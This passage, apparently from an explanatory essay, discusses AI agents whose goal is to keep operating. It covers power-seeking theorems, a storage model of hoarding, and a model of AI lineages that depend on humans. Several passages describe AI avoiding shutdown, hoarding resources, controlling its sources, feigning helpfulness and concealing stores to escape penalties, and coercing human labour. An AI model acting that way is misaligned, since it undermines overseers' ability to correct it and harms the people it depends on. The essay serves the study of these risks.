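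The theorems assume that the environment is finite and fully observable, and that the agent behaves optimally. Trained agents rarely behave optimally, and Turner later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. The theorems also count every reshuffling equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. We can therefore learn little from the theorems about whether a particular sustaining goal is dangerous. An agent whose goal is to stay in operation has a reason to avoid shutdown regardless of the count.

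*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results beyond optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a parameter can redirect the choice. Satisficing alone doesn't make the agent safer in the three-state example. If the agent accepts any reward of at least 2 and picks at random among the states that qualify, it is switched off a third of the time on average across the six assignments, as often as the maximising agent. The satisficing agent is safer if shutdown happens by default and it intervenes only when that isn't good enough. It then accepts shutdown in four of the six assignments, compared with two for the maximising agent.

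None of these results shows that agents hoard. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power also disempower others.

The conjecture is plausible because gathering resources delays reward, and a patient agent discounts delayed reward only slightly. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step from now on, or spend ten steps gathering equipment and then earn 1.5 per step. Gathering is better if γ¹⁰ × 1.5 is above 1, which requires a γ above about 0.96. An agent with γ = 0.9 starts earning immediately, and one with γ = 0.99 gathers first. This is awkward for a designer who wants to protect a slow-growing pool. Protecting the pasture that grew by a factor of 1.005 required a γ above about 0.995, and an agent that patient would also find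 long periods of accumulation worthwhile.

### When does an agent have enough?

The storage model can test the dispute directly. If an agent has unlimited storage, a 60% chance of a good step and s units in store, its chance of ever running out is (2/3)^(s+1). Each extra unit cuts the remaining risk by a third.

| Units in store | Chance of ever running out | Reduction from one more unit, in percentage points |
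|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 22 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.020% | 0.0067 |
| 30 | 0.00035% | 0.00012 |

For an agent holding 10 units, adding one more lowers the risk from about 1.2% to 0.8%. The benefit of each further unit soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so if storage has no downside, the agent always gains by adding another.

Any fixed penalty per stored unit eventually stops the agent from storing more. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for running out and 1 for each stored unit. The fourteenth unit reduces the agent's expected loss from running out by 1.14 and the fifteenth by only 0.76, so it stops at 14. Raising the penalty for running out to 1,000,000, or cutting the storage penalty to 0.001, would add only 17 units, so it would stop at 31. But if the agent treats running out as infinitely bad, no finite storage penalty will stop it.

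A maximising agent may hoard less than a sustaining one. At γ = 0.95, the agent that could exchange stored units for reward did best to keep 2 and exchange the rest. At γ = 0.999 it kept 20, so the difference shrinks when the maximising agent is more patient. The agent that must never run out is the greater danger to anyone else who needs what it stores, although a short-sighted maximising agent puts a pool at more risk.

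The goal of not running out therefore has no built-in stopping point. Sometimes the environment provides one, as when a store that loses 2% per step can never hold more than 50 units. Otherwise, the designer has to build an upper limit into the objective, such as a set point with a penalty for excess, or people have to impose one from outside.

O'Neill and colleagues discuss two kinds of outside limit for the economy, a physical cap, for example on a data centre's energy use or on computing power, and a Pigouvian tax, which charges users for the damage they cause. In the storage model, a charge of 1 per unit would hold the agent to 14 units only if its true loss from running out were 1,000, while a cap of 14 would hold it there whatever the loss. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, make the same distinction for rules of conduct. A large enough reward for the task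 can outweigh a finite penalty but not a hard prohibition, although a mistaken prohibition can be harmful. In the storage model, for example, a cap of 5 units instead of 10 would reduce the agent's expected life from 1,227 steps to 126.

An agent with a capped store can't gain by storing more than the cap, but it can still gain by controlling where its resources come from. With a store of at most 10 units, raising the chance of a good step from 60% to 70% increases the agent's expected life from 1,227 steps to about 49,000. A limit on how much of a resource the agent can store may therefore have to come with limits on its influence over the source.

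### When people are the source

AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs, so a sustaining AI might have a reason to treat people well. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model when such dependence favours alignment, defined as behaviour that benefits people. They study lineages, which are families of AI copies that share behaviour and infrastructure. Each copy either spends part of its resources on helping people or spends them all on making more copies. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the shared software, hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore some of the copies, and the lineage may be able to restore some itself.

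Even when copies depend on people to restore them, selection eliminates the helpful ones if people restore all copies equally, because helping puts them at a disadvantage and earns them nothing extra. If people favour the copies that helped, helping works as insurance against shocks, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run when some of its copies help and others don't. As with the repeated coin toss, growth compounds, so avoiding a very large loss can be worth a lower average.

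Let P be the chance of a shock in each generation and c the share of resources that helping costs. Let a be the chance that people restore a helpful copy, and 1 − a the chance that they restore an unhelpful one. Finally, let h be the lineage's ability to restore itself relative to people's ability to restore it. If people do nothing except restore copies, and a is above 1/2, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

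P/c − (1 − P)(1 − a + h)/(2a − 1)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With P = 2% and c = 10%, this gives:

| Accuracy of human restoration (a) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (h) | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Selection therefore favours alignment only when people reward the right copies accurately and the lineage can't easily restore itself. In this example, even perfect accuracy isn't enough once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it.

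Lo and Zhao describe two ways for a lineage to reach that point. The first is to invest in its own repair systems. Suppose a copy that spends a tenth of its resources on people gains an average of 0.9 extra descendants after a shock. If it could gain more than 0.9 by spending the same tenth on self-repair, selection would favour self-repair over helping, and the helpful share would fall straight to zero. The second is population growth, which can make the lineage less dependent on people even if its technology doesn't improve. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy gets less help as the AI population grows. When the population can keep growing without people, helpful behaviour eventually disappears for good.

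People may also stop checking which copies were helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who check fall behind those who don't.

Rewarding help in normal times is more robust. If targeted rewards fully offset what a copy loses by helping, selection favours complete alignment even in a lineage that can restore itself. If the targeting is 95% accurate and helping takes 10% of a copy's normal output, the reward would have to be at least 11% of that output.

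A penalty for unhelpful behaviour can be too weak or too strong. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge 10% of copies and reduce the reproduction of those they judge unhelpful. Being genuinely helpful is the best strategy only if the reduction is between about 12% and 56%. If it is smaller, copies do better by ignoring people. If it is larger, they do best by appearing helpful, because even helpful copies are sometimes misjudged and penalised. Imposing an outside limit on an agent's store raises a similar problem, since a severe penalty also gives the agent more reason to conceal what it has stored.

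The model doesn't show that a sustaining goal is safer than a maximising one. It selects lineages for growth, so any safety in it comes from dependence on people, and a maximising agent could be just as dependent. Lo and Zhao also assume that copies don't reason about their survival, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model does show that needing people gives an agent a reason to help them only if helping affects what it receives.

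### Protecting a source without serving it

An agent that leaves 80 units in the 100-unit pool protects the pool perfectly. But if the units are fish, it kills 20 of them at every step, indefinitely. The agent's goal is to keep the supply going, which differs from the fish's interests. People who supply an AI could be in a similar position if it valued only their output.

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can favour some helpful behaviour but too little to keep the human population from declining. In one simulation, where the AI couldn't restore itself at all, selection favoured a helpful share of 20%, but people needed 32%. The human population shrank as the AI population grew. With fewer people to repair it, the AI population then collapsed after further shocks, and people recovered until the AI population grew again. Lo and Zhao prove that when the AI depends completely on people for repair,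 the human population can't fall to zero, though it can still decline repeatedly.

If the AI can partly restore itself, it no longer has to collapse when the human population does. Of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, only 52% took ten human generations or fewer to reach the level of helpful behaviour people needed. Early shocks could decide the outcome by slowing the AI's growth while the human population was still increasing.

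Bengio and colleagues similarly doubt comparisons with nature. A predator that depends on its prey has a reason not to hunt it to extinction, but AI developers design their systems to do the work people do now. They therefore compare AI to an invasive species, which competes with native species instead of living off them. They also point out that an AI that still needed human labour could get it by influencing leaders, paying people or attacking infrastructure. Such an AI would have a reason to keep people working, but also to stop them from withdrawing their support.

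An agent needs an objective that includes the interests of its source in order to serve them. The agent that could feed its partner rarely did so until the partner's hunger counted in its own drive. Even then, the objective covered only hunger, and an agent with a similarly narrow objective for people could keep them well fed while overruling them about everything else.
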